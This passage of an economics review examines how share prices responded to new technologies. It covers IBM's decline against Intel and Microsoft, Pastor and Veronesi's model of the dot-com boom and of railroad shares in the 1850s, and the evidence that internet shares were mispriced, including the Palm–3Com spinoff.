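These practices are hard to copy, so firms in the same industry could fare very differently. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2008) measured these differences in *Creative destruction and firm-specific performance heterogeneity*, which covers 41 traditional US industries between 1971 and 2000 and leaves out makers of computers and software. For each firm and year, they estimated how far the firm's monthly share returns followed the market and its industry, and treated the rest as specific to the firm. If retail shares rise by 10% on average, two retailers might each gain 10%, or one might gain 40% while the other loses 20%. The industry average is the same in both cases, but the firm-specific variation is much larger in the second.

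Industries that used more IT had more firm-specific variation in both share returns and sales growth, and their productivity grew faster. The relationship held after Chun and colleagues controlled for firms' age and size, competition, research spending and debt. They interpret it as creative destruction, in which young firms and agile old firms displace the leaders, who sometimes regain the lead. The result is evidence against a simple division between doomed incumbents and successful entrants. It also suggests that investors in 1973 could not easily have known which incumbents to sell, even if they had foreseen how important computers would become.

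Age was probably still a handicap. *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things* (2026) argues that a firm entering a new line of business has to change the rules that suited the old one, which takes time and makes the new business less productive. Older firms have more rules to change, so they build a smaller version of the new business and grow more slowly when a technology requires a large change in style. In employees' reviews of their companies, staff at older firms complained more often about rules and too many meetings. These reviews are recent, so they support this explanation but don't show that rules held firms back in the 1970s.

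### IBM, Intel and Microsoft

IBM is an unusual incumbent because it already led the new technology. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, trace how it won and then lost control of computing for large organisations. In the early years it beat office-equipment makers, electronics companies and start-ups because it also supplied the software, service and advice that customers needed to put a computer to use. As IBM gained customers, it became more worthwhile to write programs for its mainframes, and those programs attracted more customers.

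The same cycle later became an obstacle. In the 1970s customers complained that IBM introduced new technology slowly and that its machines were too expensive for many useful jobs. IBM had good reason to be slow, since customers did not want to rewrite their programs for every new model. But even a competitor with a better mainframe could not break into the market, because customers would have had to abandon their software and retrain their staff.

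Rivals instead started with customers whom IBM's mainframes served poorly. Firms such as Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold minicomputers to scientists and engineers and used the revenue to improve their machines and software, until the smaller computers were good enough to compete for IBM's original customers. Bresnahan and Yin call this indirect entry. It requires a group of neglected customers that is large enough to fund years of improvement and has needs similar enough to the main market's that the product can later be sold there.

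The personal computer followed a similar route. When IBM launched its own in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both companies were free to sell to other manufacturers. Other firms soon made compatible machines, and much of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft.

Investors took a long time to recognise this. IBM was worth just over $100 billion at its peak in 1987, a year after Microsoft listed at less than $1 billion. IBM then lost about $5 billion in 1992 and $8 billion in 1993. In January 1993 Microsoft overtook it, when each was worth about $27 billion. Investors probably did not foresee in 1973 what the microprocessor would do to incumbents, since they still valued IBM so highly fourteen years later.

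IBM's market value fell by about $75 billion between 1987 and early 1993, when Microsoft and Intel together were worth roughly $50 billion, so only part of the lost value could have moved to these two suppliers. Other manufacturers gained some of the difference, and computer buyers gained from lower prices, a benefit that share prices don't measure. Investors may also have overvalued IBM in 1987.

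IBM had lost nearly three-quarters of its value in six years, but by the end of 1995 its shares had more than doubled from their 1993 low. IBM, Microsoft and Intel were then each worth roughly $50 billion, so IBM was again about as valuable as the entrant that had overtaken it. In 2010, Bresnahan and Yin thought Microsoft had reached a position like the one IBM once held, and that its control of the Windows PC was slowing progress in office computing. They expected the next challenge to come from technologies that firms were developing for consumers.

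## Dot-com prices as learning about an uncertain technology

Netscape, which made an early web browser, held the first internet IPO in August 1995. A year later the Nasdaq Composite, an index of Nasdaq-listed shares, stood at 1,114. It closed at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and fell back to 1,114 in October 2002. Many economists call this a bubble and blame irrational investors. Pastor and Veronesi argue that rational investors could have produced the same rise and fall as they learned how useful the internet would be.

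Unlike the entrants in the good-news hypothesis, many internet firms listed early, so their share prices show how investors' opinions of them changed.

### A small trial and an irreversible decision

Pastor and Veronesi's model has a large old economy, which uses existing technology, and a tiny new economy, which uses the new one. Productivity, the yearly output per unit of capital, averages about 12% in the old economy. If the whole economy switched to the new technology, that average would change by an unknown amount, ψ. When the technology appears, ψ is as likely to be negative as positive, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

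A single investor, who represents everyone, owns all the shares. She could adopt the technology everywhere at once, but that would be irreversible and as likely to make the economy less productive as more. She could also ignore it, but her best choice is to try it on a small scale, because the trial costs her nothing and she can still adopt it everywhere later. As results come in, she revises her estimate of ψ. The results are noisy, so eight years of them reduce her uncertainty only from 4 points to about 3.5.

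At the end of the trial she decides whether to convert the old economy, which uses up a fraction κ of its capital. She adopts if her estimate of ψ is at least

ψ* = −ln(1 − κ) / A + ½ (γ − 1) A σ²

where σ is her remaining uncertainty, γ is her aversion to risk, and A measures how long the change will matter:

A = τ − (1 − e^(−φτ)) / φ

Here τ is the number of years left until the model ends and she consumes her wealth, and φ is the speed at which productivity moves to its new average. A is a little shorter than τ because productivity takes a few years to reach that average.

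The first term of the threshold is the cost of conversion, spread over the years in which the investor benefits. The second is the extra productivity she requires for taking the risk. It rises with A because a mistaken adoption does more damage the longer it lasts. In the baseline version, κ is 10%, γ is 4 and τ is 21 years. A is then 18.2, the first term is 0.6 percentage points and the second is 3.3, so she adopts the technology only if she expects it to raise productivity from about 12% to about 16%. Even if conversion were free, she would reject a technology she expected to add 3 percentage points. When a technology first appears, it has only about a 2% chance of clearing the threshold.

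### How good news can lower prices

Suppose a new-economy share will pay 200 if the technology succeeds and nothing if it fails, with even odds and an interest rate of zero. While the technology is small, its failure would not affect the rest of an investor's wealth, so the share is worth 100 to her. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, its failure would reduce the rest of her wealth too. The share then pays only when she is richer and a dollar is worth less to her, so she values it less. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her after failure as after success, the share is worth 200 / (1 + 3), or 50. With the model's risk aversion of 4, that ratio arises if failure would leave her about a quarter poorer than success.

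Successful trials increase the payoff that investors expect, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will depend on the technology. Some made-up numbers show how the two effects combine:

| Stage | Payoff if the technology succeeds | Value of a dollar after failure, relative to success | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology appears | 200 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Promising trials | 300 | 1.2 | 136 |
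| Adoption almost certain | 320 | 3.0 | 80 |

The news is good at every stage, but the price rises and then falls. When adoption is very unlikely, a slightly better estimate of ψ barely raises the probability of adoption, so the larger expected payoff affects the price more than the extra risk does. Close to the threshold, the same improvement raises that probability a great deal, and the extra risk has the larger effect.

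Pastor and Veronesi isolate the effect of risk by comparing an estimate of ψ just below the adoption threshold with one just above it. Expected profits are nearly the same in both cases. Below the threshold, the technology stays small, and uncertainty about ψ raises the price of new-economy shares because growth compounds. Capital with an equal chance of growing at 0% or 10% a year for 18 years ends up, on average, 3.3 times as large, while capital that grows at a steady 5% ends up 2.4 times as large. With the baseline numbers, this effect adds about 22% to the price. Above the threshold, the investor adopts the technology, and the same uncertainty lowers the price by about 75%. New-economy shares are therefore worth about a fifth as much just above the threshold as just below it.

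Old-economy shares are also worth about 55% less, on the same numbers, after an adoption that barely clears the threshold. The investor adopts anyway because she cares about her expected wealth and its risk, not about the market value of her shares. Firms that tried to maximise their own value could end up in the same position. In a second version of the model, each firm decides for itself, and a technology works better when more firms use it. Each firm that adopts adds to the risk that all investors bear but suffers only a small part of the harm. This version matches the original exactly, but only because Pastor and Veronesi set the size of the benefit from shared use to produce the match.

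Shares in the old economy also drop when the technology first appears. The chance that the whole economy will gamble on it raises the discount rate, and investors may have to pay for conversion. The price formulas in Pastor and Veronesi (2008), *Technical Appendix to Accompany Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, imply an immediate fall of only about 2% with the baseline numbers. Hobijn and Jovanovic's model can produce a fall of 61% because incumbents lose their business to entrants. In Pastor and Veronesi's model, incumbents eventually adopt the technology themselves, and entrants have no exclusive claim to it. Their example is Amazon, which used the internet early but didn't own it. The model is therefore a theory of why entrants' shares rise and fall, and it can't show which firms a new technology will ruin.

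### A pattern that investors could not trade on

The investor in the model always expects a positive return that compensates her for the risk, so she never expects prices to fall. On average, she gets that return. The rise and fall in prices appears only when someone looks back and selects the technologies that the economy adopted.

Pastor and Veronesi show this by simulating the economy 50,000 times. In the small minority of runs that end in adoption, investors must have received mostly good news, because the estimate of ψ started at zero and finished above the threshold. On average, new-economy shares in these runs rise and then fall, and their market-to-book ratio drops by 2.9 from peak to bottom over five years. In a tenth of these runs, the drop takes less than 2.6 years. In the other runs, the shares drift down slightly. Across all 50,000 runs, average returns equal expected returns.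 An investor who sold new-economy shares whenever they had risen sharply would not have profited on average, because she could not have known during the rise whether the run would end in adoption.

A fair test would therefore include technologies that failed to spread, but Pastor and Veronesi test only the internet and the railroad, both of which succeeded. They also mention the biotechnology boom of the early 1980s, after which most biotechnology shares lost three-quarters of their value. Biotechnology did not spread through the whole economy in that decade, so its shares probably fell because of bad news about the firms or because they had been too expensive. The same could be true of internet shares.

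### The internet test

To test the model on the internet, Pastor and Veronesi use Nasdaq to represent the new economy and the New York and American stock exchanges to represent the old. They shorten the trial from eight years to six because the internet spread quickly. The shorter trial raises the threshold to about 4.4 points, since the investor has less time to learn, and makes the rise and fall in prices steeper.

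| | Model, average of adopted technologies | Data, 1992-2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of new-economy shares | falls from 0.9 to 0.7, then rises to 1.65 | falls from 1.2 to 1.0, then rises to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002 |
| Volatility of new-economy shares | rises to over 65% a year | 17% in 1992, 11% in 1995, 47% at the start of 2002 |
| Volatility of old-economy shares | doubles to 38% | 13% in 1992, 8% in 1995, 21% at the end of 2002 |
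| Value of new-economy shares | rises fivefold, then halves | rises fourfold from 1996 to March 2000, then returns to its 1996 level by October 2002 |
| Productivity | starts to rise at adoption | growth rises from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 |

The volatility figures are annualized standard deviations of returns. The productivity figures are three-year averages of growth in multifactor productivity, also called total factor productivity.

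The resemblance is close, and the rise in beta is its most distinctive part. Investor overexcitement alone gives no particular reason why Nasdaq should have become twice as sensitive to the rest of the market. Three studies by other economists, two on firms and one on industries, also support the model's predictions about risk. Sreedhar Bharath and Siva Viswanathan examined 252 traditional firms that launched commercial websites between 1995 and 2004. Firm-specific risk rose for those that launched before March 2000, while later adopters became more exposed to market-wide risk. Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips studied industry booms from 1972 to 2004 and found that betas rose afterwards in competitive industries, but did not find clear support for the model in concentrated ones.

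The adoption date is much less convincing. In the model, the economy adopts a technology when share prices reach their lowest point and betas peak. Pastor and Veronesi used this rule to date adoption to 2002, so the date can't also be evidence that the model explains those prices. They acknowledge that they are jointly testing whether the model is right and whether the economy had adopted the internet by 2002. Other measures of adoption don't point to a particular year. The number of web servers grew from about 23,000 in mid-1995 to 30 million in mid-2001 and 65 million in mid-2005.

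Much of the apparent agreement on 2002 also comes from how they measure risk. Each beta and volatility figure in the table covers the previous 500 trading days (about two years), so the 47% at the start of 2002 describes 2000 and 2001. Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, measured volatility within each calendar year instead. By that measure, Nasdaq's volatility peaked at 47% in 2000 and fell to 34% by 2002, whereas the model predicts a peak at adoption. Volatility on the other two exchanges did keep rising, from 18% to 21%, as the model predicts.

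Other events could have raised risk across the market. A recession and the September 11 attacks hit the United States in 2001, and accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom followed over the next year. Each gave investors a reason to demand higher returns on all shares. Nasdaq's beta would probably have risen too, since shares in young firms with distant profits tend to fall most when investors become nervous.

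Nasdaq is also a poor match for the tiny new economy in the model. When the index peaked, Microsoft was worth $516 billion, Cisco $456 billion, Intel $395 billion and Dell $130 billion. All four were incumbents by then, having listed before the first website appeared in 1991. Together they were worth about 15% of US GDP, so investors could hardly have treated the new economy's fate as a minor risk. Yet the model explains high prices by assuming that this risk was still small enough to diversify away. Separating firms by exchange also puts IBM, which was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, in the old economy.

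### Railroads before the Civil War

Pastor and Veronesi also tried the model on early US railroads, whose share prices, as far as they knew, nobody had analysed before. The network grew from 23 miles in 1830 to 9,021 in 1850 and 30,626 in 1860. The railroads' success was far from obvious at the start. Critics warned that sparks from the engines would set fire to fields, and in the late 1840s waterways still carried most freight. By 1860 the railroad had become the dominant form of transport.

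Using monthly prices from the New York Stock Exchange, they compared an index of railroad shares with an index of all other shares. They put large-scale adoption at around 1857. Three events in 1856 support that date: the completion of the Illinois Central (then the longest railroad in the world), the opening of California's first railroad, and the first crossing of the Mississippi by a railroad bridge.

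Between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad shares lost 58.3% of their value and other shares lost 33.9%. The railroads' beta rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856 and fell to about 1.0 just after 1857. Volatility jumped in 1857, to 33.5% for railroads and 23.1% for other shares. The price-dividend ratios also fell as the model predicts:

| | 1846 | 1852 | 1857 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 24.9 | 15.8 | 6.5 |
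| Other shares | 14.0 | 12.8 | 9.1 |

The test is valuable because the model was not designed to fit the 1850s and because the date is based partly on events outside the stock market. But those events could also support other dates. An all-rail route from the East reached Chicago in 1853, and most of the building west of the Mississippi came after the Civil War.

The data are also thin. The index includes only 41 railroads, and no month before 1848 has usable prices for more than five of them. Each beta comes from 36 monthly returns, so the margins of error are wide. Borrowing could also explain part of the pattern. Like the electric utilities of the 1920s, railroads raised much of their money by selling bonds. This would have made their shares react more strongly to bad news, raising both their beta and their volatility.

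The financial panic of 1857 makes it harder to identify why railroad shares fell. An embezzlement at the Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Company came to light in August, a ship carrying government gold sank in September, and banks failed in October. Falling grain prices and British withdrawals from American banks also contributed. The economist Frederic Mishkin found that interest rates rose and share prices fell several months before the bank failures, and Pastor and Veronesi use this to argue that the panic was not the whole cause. Railroad shares had also been falling since 1853.

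However, railroad shares might have fallen for four years simply because companies built too many lines. Total investment in railroads rose from about $300 million in 1850 to about $1,150 million in 1860, and some of the new lines must have competed with old ones for traffic. The model can't represent overbuilding, because its investor puts only a negligible amount of capital into the new technology. Pastor and Veronesi recognise this as a weakness in applying the model to the internet too, since telecommunications companies laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre in the 1990s that was still unused when they wrote their paper.

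### Whether uncertainty justified the peak

A model that explains the shape of a boom doesn't show that prices at the top were reasonable. Pastor and Veronesi took up that question in the 2004 paper, which a journal published in 2006. They argue that standard valuations of internet firms left out the effect of uncertainty about growth. If a dividend D grows at a rate g for ever, the share is worth

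P = D / (r − g)

With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%, a share paying a dividend of 1 is worth 20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth either 12.5 or 50, which averages 31.25. Average growth is 5% in both cases, but uncertainty raises the price by more than half because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

The paper's own example relies on extreme growth rates. A share that trades at 50 times its dividend, with a discount rate of 20%, needs growth of 18% a year if investors know the growth rate. If growth is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 points, average growth of 13.06% is enough. But that calculation allows growth as high as 19.99% a year for ever, almost equal to the discount rate, and about two-thirds of the share's value comes from the highest tenth of possible growth rates.

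To avoid assuming endless growth, Pastor and Veronesi built a fuller model in which a firm earns unusual profits only until competition arrives, on average after 20 years. They used it to calculate how uncertain investors had to be about Nasdaq's future profits to justify its market-to-book ratio of 8.55 on 10 March 2000. The answer depends on how much more profit, as a percentage of book value, investors expected Nasdaq firms to earn than firms on the other exchanges. It also depends on the equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares rather than safe bonds. If both were 3% a year and investors were certain about Nasdaq's future profits, the model gives a ratio of 4.87. Uncertainty with a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points raises it to 8.55.

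They then checked whether that much uncertainty was believable. More uncertainty makes prices react more strongly to news, so the model also predicts Nasdaq's volatility. With uncertainty of 3.38 points, it predicts volatility of 46.7%, compared with actual volatility of 41.5% in March 2000 and 47.0% over the whole year. Without uncertainty, it predicts about 25%.

This is a good result, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. The table holds expected extra profits at 3% a year and changes the other two:

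| Equity premium | Average years until competition arrives | Uncertainty needed (percentage points) | Volatility predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2.08 | 27.8% |
| 3% | 20 | 3.38 | 46.7% |
| 5% | 20 | 4.57 | 75.7% |
| 3% | 15 | 4.61 | 65.8% |

Pastor and Veronesi regard any equity premium between 1% and 5% as plausible, but the predicted volatility is far too low at one end of that range and far too high at the other. Changing the expected profits can bring predicted volatility back in line with actual volatility, for example when the equity premium and extra profits are both 4%. Their own estimate of the premium at the end of 1999 is 1.8%. They calculated it from share prices on the New York and American exchanges, assuming those shares were fairly priced. If investors were overpaying for all shares in 1999, the estimate would be too low, and Nasdaq's prices would look more reasonable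 than they were.

The assumption about profits is also demanding. In late 1999 Nasdaq firms earned about 10% a year on their book value, while firms on the other two exchanges earned nearly 19%. Investors had to expect Nasdaq firms to become more profitable than the others and stay ahead, on average, for two decades. Stock analysts did expect such a reversal, forecasting long-term earnings growth of 28.8% a year for the average Nasdaq firm against 15.1% for the others. Pastor and Veronesi also note that drug companies averaged profits of 25% on book value for 45 years, although firms in a single industry with patents can keep rivals out more easily than firms across a whole exchange can.

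Microsoft's market-to-book ratio was 18.79, and the model matches the stock's price and volatility even if investors expected no extra profits. Yahoo's price implied about a 1 in 152 chance that it would be as profitable over the next 12 years as Microsoft had been over the previous 12, which is not absurd. Amazon's price is harder to explain. The company had just lost more than its book value in a year, and the model matches its price and volatility only if investors expected extra profits of 10% a year for 15 years. Even then, in the model's typical outcome, Amazon's book value in 2014 is still below its 1999 level, so most of the value came from a small chance of enormous success.

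Among 2,691 Nasdaq firms, those whose prices took the most uncertainty to explain also tended to have the most volatile shares, with a correlation of 53%. Pastor and Veronesi take this as evidence that uncertainty drove both the high prices and the volatility. But short-term speculators can also make a share both expensive and volatile, so the correlation does not rule out mispricing. Pastor and Veronesi claim only that the prices alone do not prove investors were irrational, not that investors were fully rational.

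### Two explanations of the crash

Pastor and Veronesi's two papers explain the fall in prices differently. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, prices fall despite good news about the technology, because the whole economy is about to depend on it. Their paper on Nasdaq's peak attributes most of the fall in 2000 to bad news about profits. Nasdaq firms earned 9% on their book value in 1999 and lost 3% in 2000. An investor who had expected extra profits of 3% a year should have cut that estimate to 0.9%. In the model, this lowers the market-to-book ratio from 6.9 at the end of 1999 to 3.4 a year later, close to the actual ratio of 3.5.

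The profits explanation is more convincing for 2000 because it follows from losses that firms reported. Those losses also weaken the adoption explanation, in which investors learn about the technology from the new economy's results. Poor results should have made adoption less likely and reduced the risk to the whole economy. Nasdaq's return on book value fell further in 2001, to about −20%, although much of that came from companies writing off the cost of bad acquisitions.

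Both explanations could still be partly right, because a technology can be very useful without making money for the firms that introduced it. In one version of the adoption model that Pastor and Veronesi examine, workers eventually receive all the productivity gains, and stock prices still rise and fall, but less sharply. Investors in 2001 could have concluded that the internet would change every business and also that most internet companies would earn little from it. They may also have been demanding higher returns. The equity premium that Pastor and Veronesi infer from prices on the other exchanges rose from 1.8% at the end of 1999 to 3.2% at the end of 2002, but a recession and investors' fear could have caused that increase even if the internet played no part.

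## Evidence that dot-com shares were mispriced

High enough expected growth can justify almost any share price, and Pastor and Veronesi showed that uncertainty about growth could justify even the Nasdaq's peak. Economists who think investors overpaid have therefore looked for evidence that depends less on forecasts. Some calculated how much a whole industry would have had to grow to justify its share prices. Others looked for cases where the same asset traded at two prices, or where prices moved on days when investors learned nothing new.

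### How much growth the prices required

Ofek and Richardson, in *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, studied 400 firms that the investment bank Morgan Stanley classed as pure internet companies, a group that excluded Cisco and Microsoft. In February 2000 these firms accounted for 6% of the US stock market's value and about a fifth of its trading. As a group they were losing money, so to calculate a price-earnings ratio, Ofek and Richardson assumed that every firm already had the profit margin of its old-economy counterpart. Online retailers, for example, were worth $72.7 billion and had yearly sales of $4.46 billion. At the 1.9% margin of ordinary retailers, those sales would have produced a profit of $85 million, so investors were paying 856 times that hypothetical profit. The ratio for the whole sector was 605.

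They then calculated how fast profits had to grow for that ratio to fall to 20, which is high by historical standards:

605 = 20 × ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^T

Here g is the yearly growth of profits, r is the return that investors require, and T is the number of years of fast growth. If investors require 16% a year and the fast growth lasts ten years, g is 63%. Even if they require no return, g is 41%. Between 1951 and 1998, only about 2% of firms grew by more than 31% a year over ten years, but the entire sector had to exceed that rate to justify its share prices.

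Uncertainty does less to justify the industry-wide prices in this calculation than it does to justify a single firm's price, because any one firm could turn out to be the next Microsoft, but an industry's total sales are limited by what its customers spend. Uncertainty lowers the growth rate that investors have to regard as typical, but not the average profit they have to expect. With a required return of 16%, expected profits after ten years must be about 133 times the assumed starting level, whatever probabilities investors assign to different outcomes. For online retailers the multiple is nearly 190. To earn that much at ordinary margins, they would need sales of about $840 billion, more than a quarter of all US retail sales in 2000.

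More optimistic assumptions reduce the sales that online retailers needed to justify their share prices. If investors required a return of 10%, the retailers would need sales of about $500 billion, and also assuming a 4% margin would lower that to around $235 billion. Ofek and Richardson point out that many internet firms' own business plans aimed only for old-economy margins, and only after years of growth. They describe their case as circumstantial, which seems fair. The share prices depended on several favourable assumptions holding at once for hundreds of competing firms, but none of the assumptions was impossible.

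### Why sceptics did not push prices down

Investors who think a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, at a lower price if they are right. Ofek and Richardson argue in a second paper, *DotCom Mania*, that too few investors could or would short internet shares. Suppose half of all investors think a share is worth 100 and the other half think 20. If both groups trade freely, the price settles at around 60. If the pessimists can't sell short, they can only stay away, and the price moves towards 100 although nobody has become more optimistic.

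In February 2000 short sellers had borrowed 2.8% of the average internet firm's shares, compared with 1.8% for other firms. Internet shares were also more expensive to borrow. A short seller leaves the proceeds of the sale with the lender as a deposit and earns interest on it, at a lower rate when the shares are scarce. The rate was about 1.1 percentage points lower for internet shares than for other shares, and nearly half of internet shares were in the most expensive tenth of the market to borrow.

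But one percentage point a year is a small cost for anyone who expects a share to lose half its value. The risk that prices would rise before they fell explains more. Between January 1999 and February 2000, over 90% of the internet firms had at least one month in which their shares rose by 80% or more. An equally weighted portfolio of them rose 64% in its best month, so an investor who had bet $100 against the whole sector could have lost $64 in 22 trading days. These swings came partly from real uncertainty about the internet. That uncertainty could justify high prices, but it could also keep prices too high by making it risky to bet against them.

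Hedge funds held proportionally more technology shares than the market did during the dot-com boom, even though they were free to sell short and take large risks. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the quarterly share filings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, defining technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq firms with the highest prices relative to sales. The funds' excess holdings peaked in September 1999, six months before the Nasdaq did. The filings omit short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked the funds' returns and found that short sales had not cancelled out the exposure.

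Hedge funds' technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter, because the funds tended to sell each share before its price collapsed. They showed no such skill with other shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the managers knew prices were too high and held technology shares anyway to profit from the boom. The largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, in a year when all Nasdaq shares were worth over $5 trillion, so no single fund could have ended the boom by selling. Each did better to hold on until others were about to sell. Tiger Management, the large manager with the smallest technology holdings, was right about prices but closed before the crash.

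A manager who thought technology shares were fairly priced would also have held them, and could have sold at the right time by judging each firm's profits better. The holdings alone don't show what the managers believed, but they make it hard to blame the boom on amateurs. Part of Ofek and Richardson's evidence is that institutions held a median of 26% of an internet firm's shares, against 40% for other firms. But Griffin, Harris and colleagues found that institutions bought more of the newly supplied technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. When prices began to fall, institutions sold and individuals bought faster.

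### Lock-ups, known dates and insiders

A firm that goes public usually sells only 15% to 20% of its shares. The founders, employees and early backers who own the rest normally agree to a lock-up, which stops them from selling for about six months. When it ends, these insiders, who may be less optimistic than outside shareholders, can sell without borrowing shares. Ofek and Richardson estimate that the internet shares released from lock-ups were worth a total of $70 billion by November 1999 and $270 billion by the end of April 2000. Their index of internet shares stood at 830 at the end of November, 1,030 on 1 March and 430 on 30 April.

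The timing fits, but so would other causes of a fall that spring, such as the losses that internet firms were reporting. Individual firms are a better test, because each prospectus gives the date when the lock-up ends. In the ten days before that date, internet shares fell by about 4.5% relative to other internet shares, compared with 1% to 2% in studies of other firms. In the published version, Ofek and Richardson (2003) report longer-run excess returns as low as −33% after lock-ups ended. Uncertainty about the internet can't explain why a price falls around a date that investors knew in advance. However, this longer decline did not follow lock-ups that ended after the crash had begun. Ofek and Richardson reply that the optimists had already given up by then, which may be true but makes the theory harder to test.

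Prices also moved too predictably soon after listing. The banks that sold the shares could not publish research on the firm for the first 25 days, and their reports after that were nearly always favourable. In the ten days before the ban ended, internet shares rose 13% relative to their index, compared with 3.5% for other firms in an earlier period. The case of Andover.net is even harder to explain. On 7 December 1999 the company sold its shares through an online auction open to all investors. The auction cleared at $24, but the company chose to charge $18. The next day the shares reached $63.38, so some buyers paid more than two and a half times the clearing price of an auction they could have entered the day before.

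Insiders' trades are some evidence against mispricing. At old-economy firms, shares usually do badly after insiders sell. Ofek and Richardson report that two studies of internet companies, one by Paul Schultz and Mir Zaman and one by Lisa Meulbroek, did not find this pattern, so there was little sign that managers were selling shares they knew to be overpriced. Uncertainty explains this result better than it explains the other evidence, because managers may have known no more than anyone else about how large the internet would become. But the result is weak evidence that the prices were right. Both studies date from 2000, when researchers could see little of the fall that followed, and an insider who knows a firm's accounts doesn't necessarily know when investors will lose their enthusiasm.

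### 3Com and Palm

One of the tests needs no forecast at all. 3Com, which made networking equipment, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000 it sold about 5% of Palm to the public and announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Investors could therefore buy Palm directly or get it by buying 3Com. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract*, compared the closing prices on the first day:

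| | Per 3Com share |
|---|---|
| Price of a 3Com share | $81.81 |
| Palm shares that came with it (1.525 × $95.06) | $144.97 |
| Implied value of the rest of 3Com | −$63.16 |

Across all of 3Com's shares, the last line comes to about minus $22 billion. Yet 3Com's other business was profitable, and the company held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Doubt about the future of hand-held computers can't explain the negative value, because both share prices depended on that future.

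Newspapers reported the anomaly the next day, but it lasted for more than two months. Lamont and Thaler found 18 cases between 1996 and 2000 in which a parent company sold less than a fifth of a subsidiary and promised to distribute the rest to its own shareholders. In six of them, all involving technology firms, the parent's share price at some point implied that its other assets had negative value.

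Investors who noticed could in theory have bought 3Com, sold Palm short and waited, but Palm shares were hard to borrow. By July, short sellers had sold 147.6% of the shares Palm had issued to the public, which is possible because a buyer can lend the same share out again. On 17 March, a Palm share cost $55.25, while prices in the options market, where traders can bet against a share without borrowing it, implied that it was worth $39.12. Lamont and Thaler conclude that the price was wrong even though hardly anyone could profit from the error.

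Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, dispute this. Owners of the traded shares could lend them to short sellers for a fee, which the paper puts at about 25% a year in April and about 50% after early May. 3Com could not lend its own Palm shares, so a traded share was worth more than one held by 3Com. In their example, a Palm share that costs $100 and will earn $28 in net lending income before the handover is worth only $72 inside 3Com. Using the options market's price for Palm at a later date, they value the rest of 3Com at about $7 a share on 16 March, compared with minus $63 on the first day. The handover was also uncertain until 8 May, when 3Com set a date after a favourable tax ruling. In 30% of 84 similar cases, the two prices never converged.

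This explains why nobody could easily make money from the gap, and it accounts for much of the movement in both prices. But when someone borrows a share and sells it, the buyer becomes its new owner, so there must always be some owners who aren't lending. Those owners paid a price that included Palm's lending income but didn't receive that income. To make their choice rational, Cherkes and colleagues suppose that in March these investors saw a 30% chance that the handover would fail, and believed that failure would destroy 57% of the value of the Palm shares inside 3Com. That reason no longer applied after 8 May. On 11 May, preferring Palm without lending the shares made sense only if the rest of 3Com was worth less than $4.50 a share. 3Com had recently held more than twice that in cash and securities, and the rest of the company was worth about $13 a share once Palm had gone.

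Some investors almost certainly overpaid for Palm, but it is less clear how far this evidence applies to other dot-com shares. Palm's publicly available shares were worth about $2.5 billion, and very few shares were as hard to borrow. Lamont and Thaler argue that if investors could get such a simple comparison wrong, they could also have been wrong about valuations that nobody can check. This is a reason to suspect wider mispricing, but it gives no estimate of its size.

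### Incumbents that went online

Shares in 3Com, an established firm, fell 21% on the day its subsidiary Palm listed, even though 3Com still owned 95% of Palm and Palm's shares had risen 150% above their offer price. In the four such listings where the parent's other assets had a negative implied value from the first day, parents lost 14% on average. In the other 14, they lost about 1%. Lamont and Thaler argue that enthusiasts had held the parent only to own the subsidiary, and switched to the subsidiary's shares as soon as they could.

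It is harder to establish whether old-economy shares in general fell because dot-coms rose. Between 14 January and 7 March 2000 the Dow Jones index lost 16% and the Nasdaq Composite gained 19%. Over the next five weeks the Dow recovered most of its loss and the Nasdaq fell by about a sixth. Investors may have expected internet firms to take the incumbents' customers and then changed their minds, or they may simply have moved money from one fashionable group of shares to another. A few weeks of index movements can't show which. Brunnermeier and Nagel also found that the boom and crash on Nasdaq were largely confined to the fifth of firms with the highest prices relative to sales, so the division was not strictly between old and new exchanges.

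Incumbents could benefit from investors' enthusiasm for the internet by announcing plans to enter the business. In 1998 Zapata, which made sausage casings and fish oil, said it would buy internet businesses. It bid for the search company Excite, which turned it down for a "complete lack of synergy". Zapata dropped the plan when internet shares weakened in the autumn, but on 23 December it announced an internet subsidiary called Zap.com, and Zapata's shares rose 98%.

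Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied firms that changed to internet-related names. In the ten days around the announcement, these firms' shares rose by about 74% more than expected, and did not fall back in the period studied. The gain was similar whether or not the firm had much to do with the internet. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 147 firms between June 1998 and August 1999, the renamed firms' shares gained 53% more over five days than a matched group of internet shares.

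A new name can signal that a firm is changing its business, and a firm in an uncertain industry may be worth more than the same firm in a dull one. But changing a name costs almost nothing, so it gives investors little information, and this explanation fails for firms that had little or no internet business. The study's main limitation is that the firms were small. They were worth $54 million on average and mostly traded outside the main exchanges, so a few excited buyers could move their prices. The study is good evidence that some investors were careless, but it reveals little about the price of Cisco or Yahoo.

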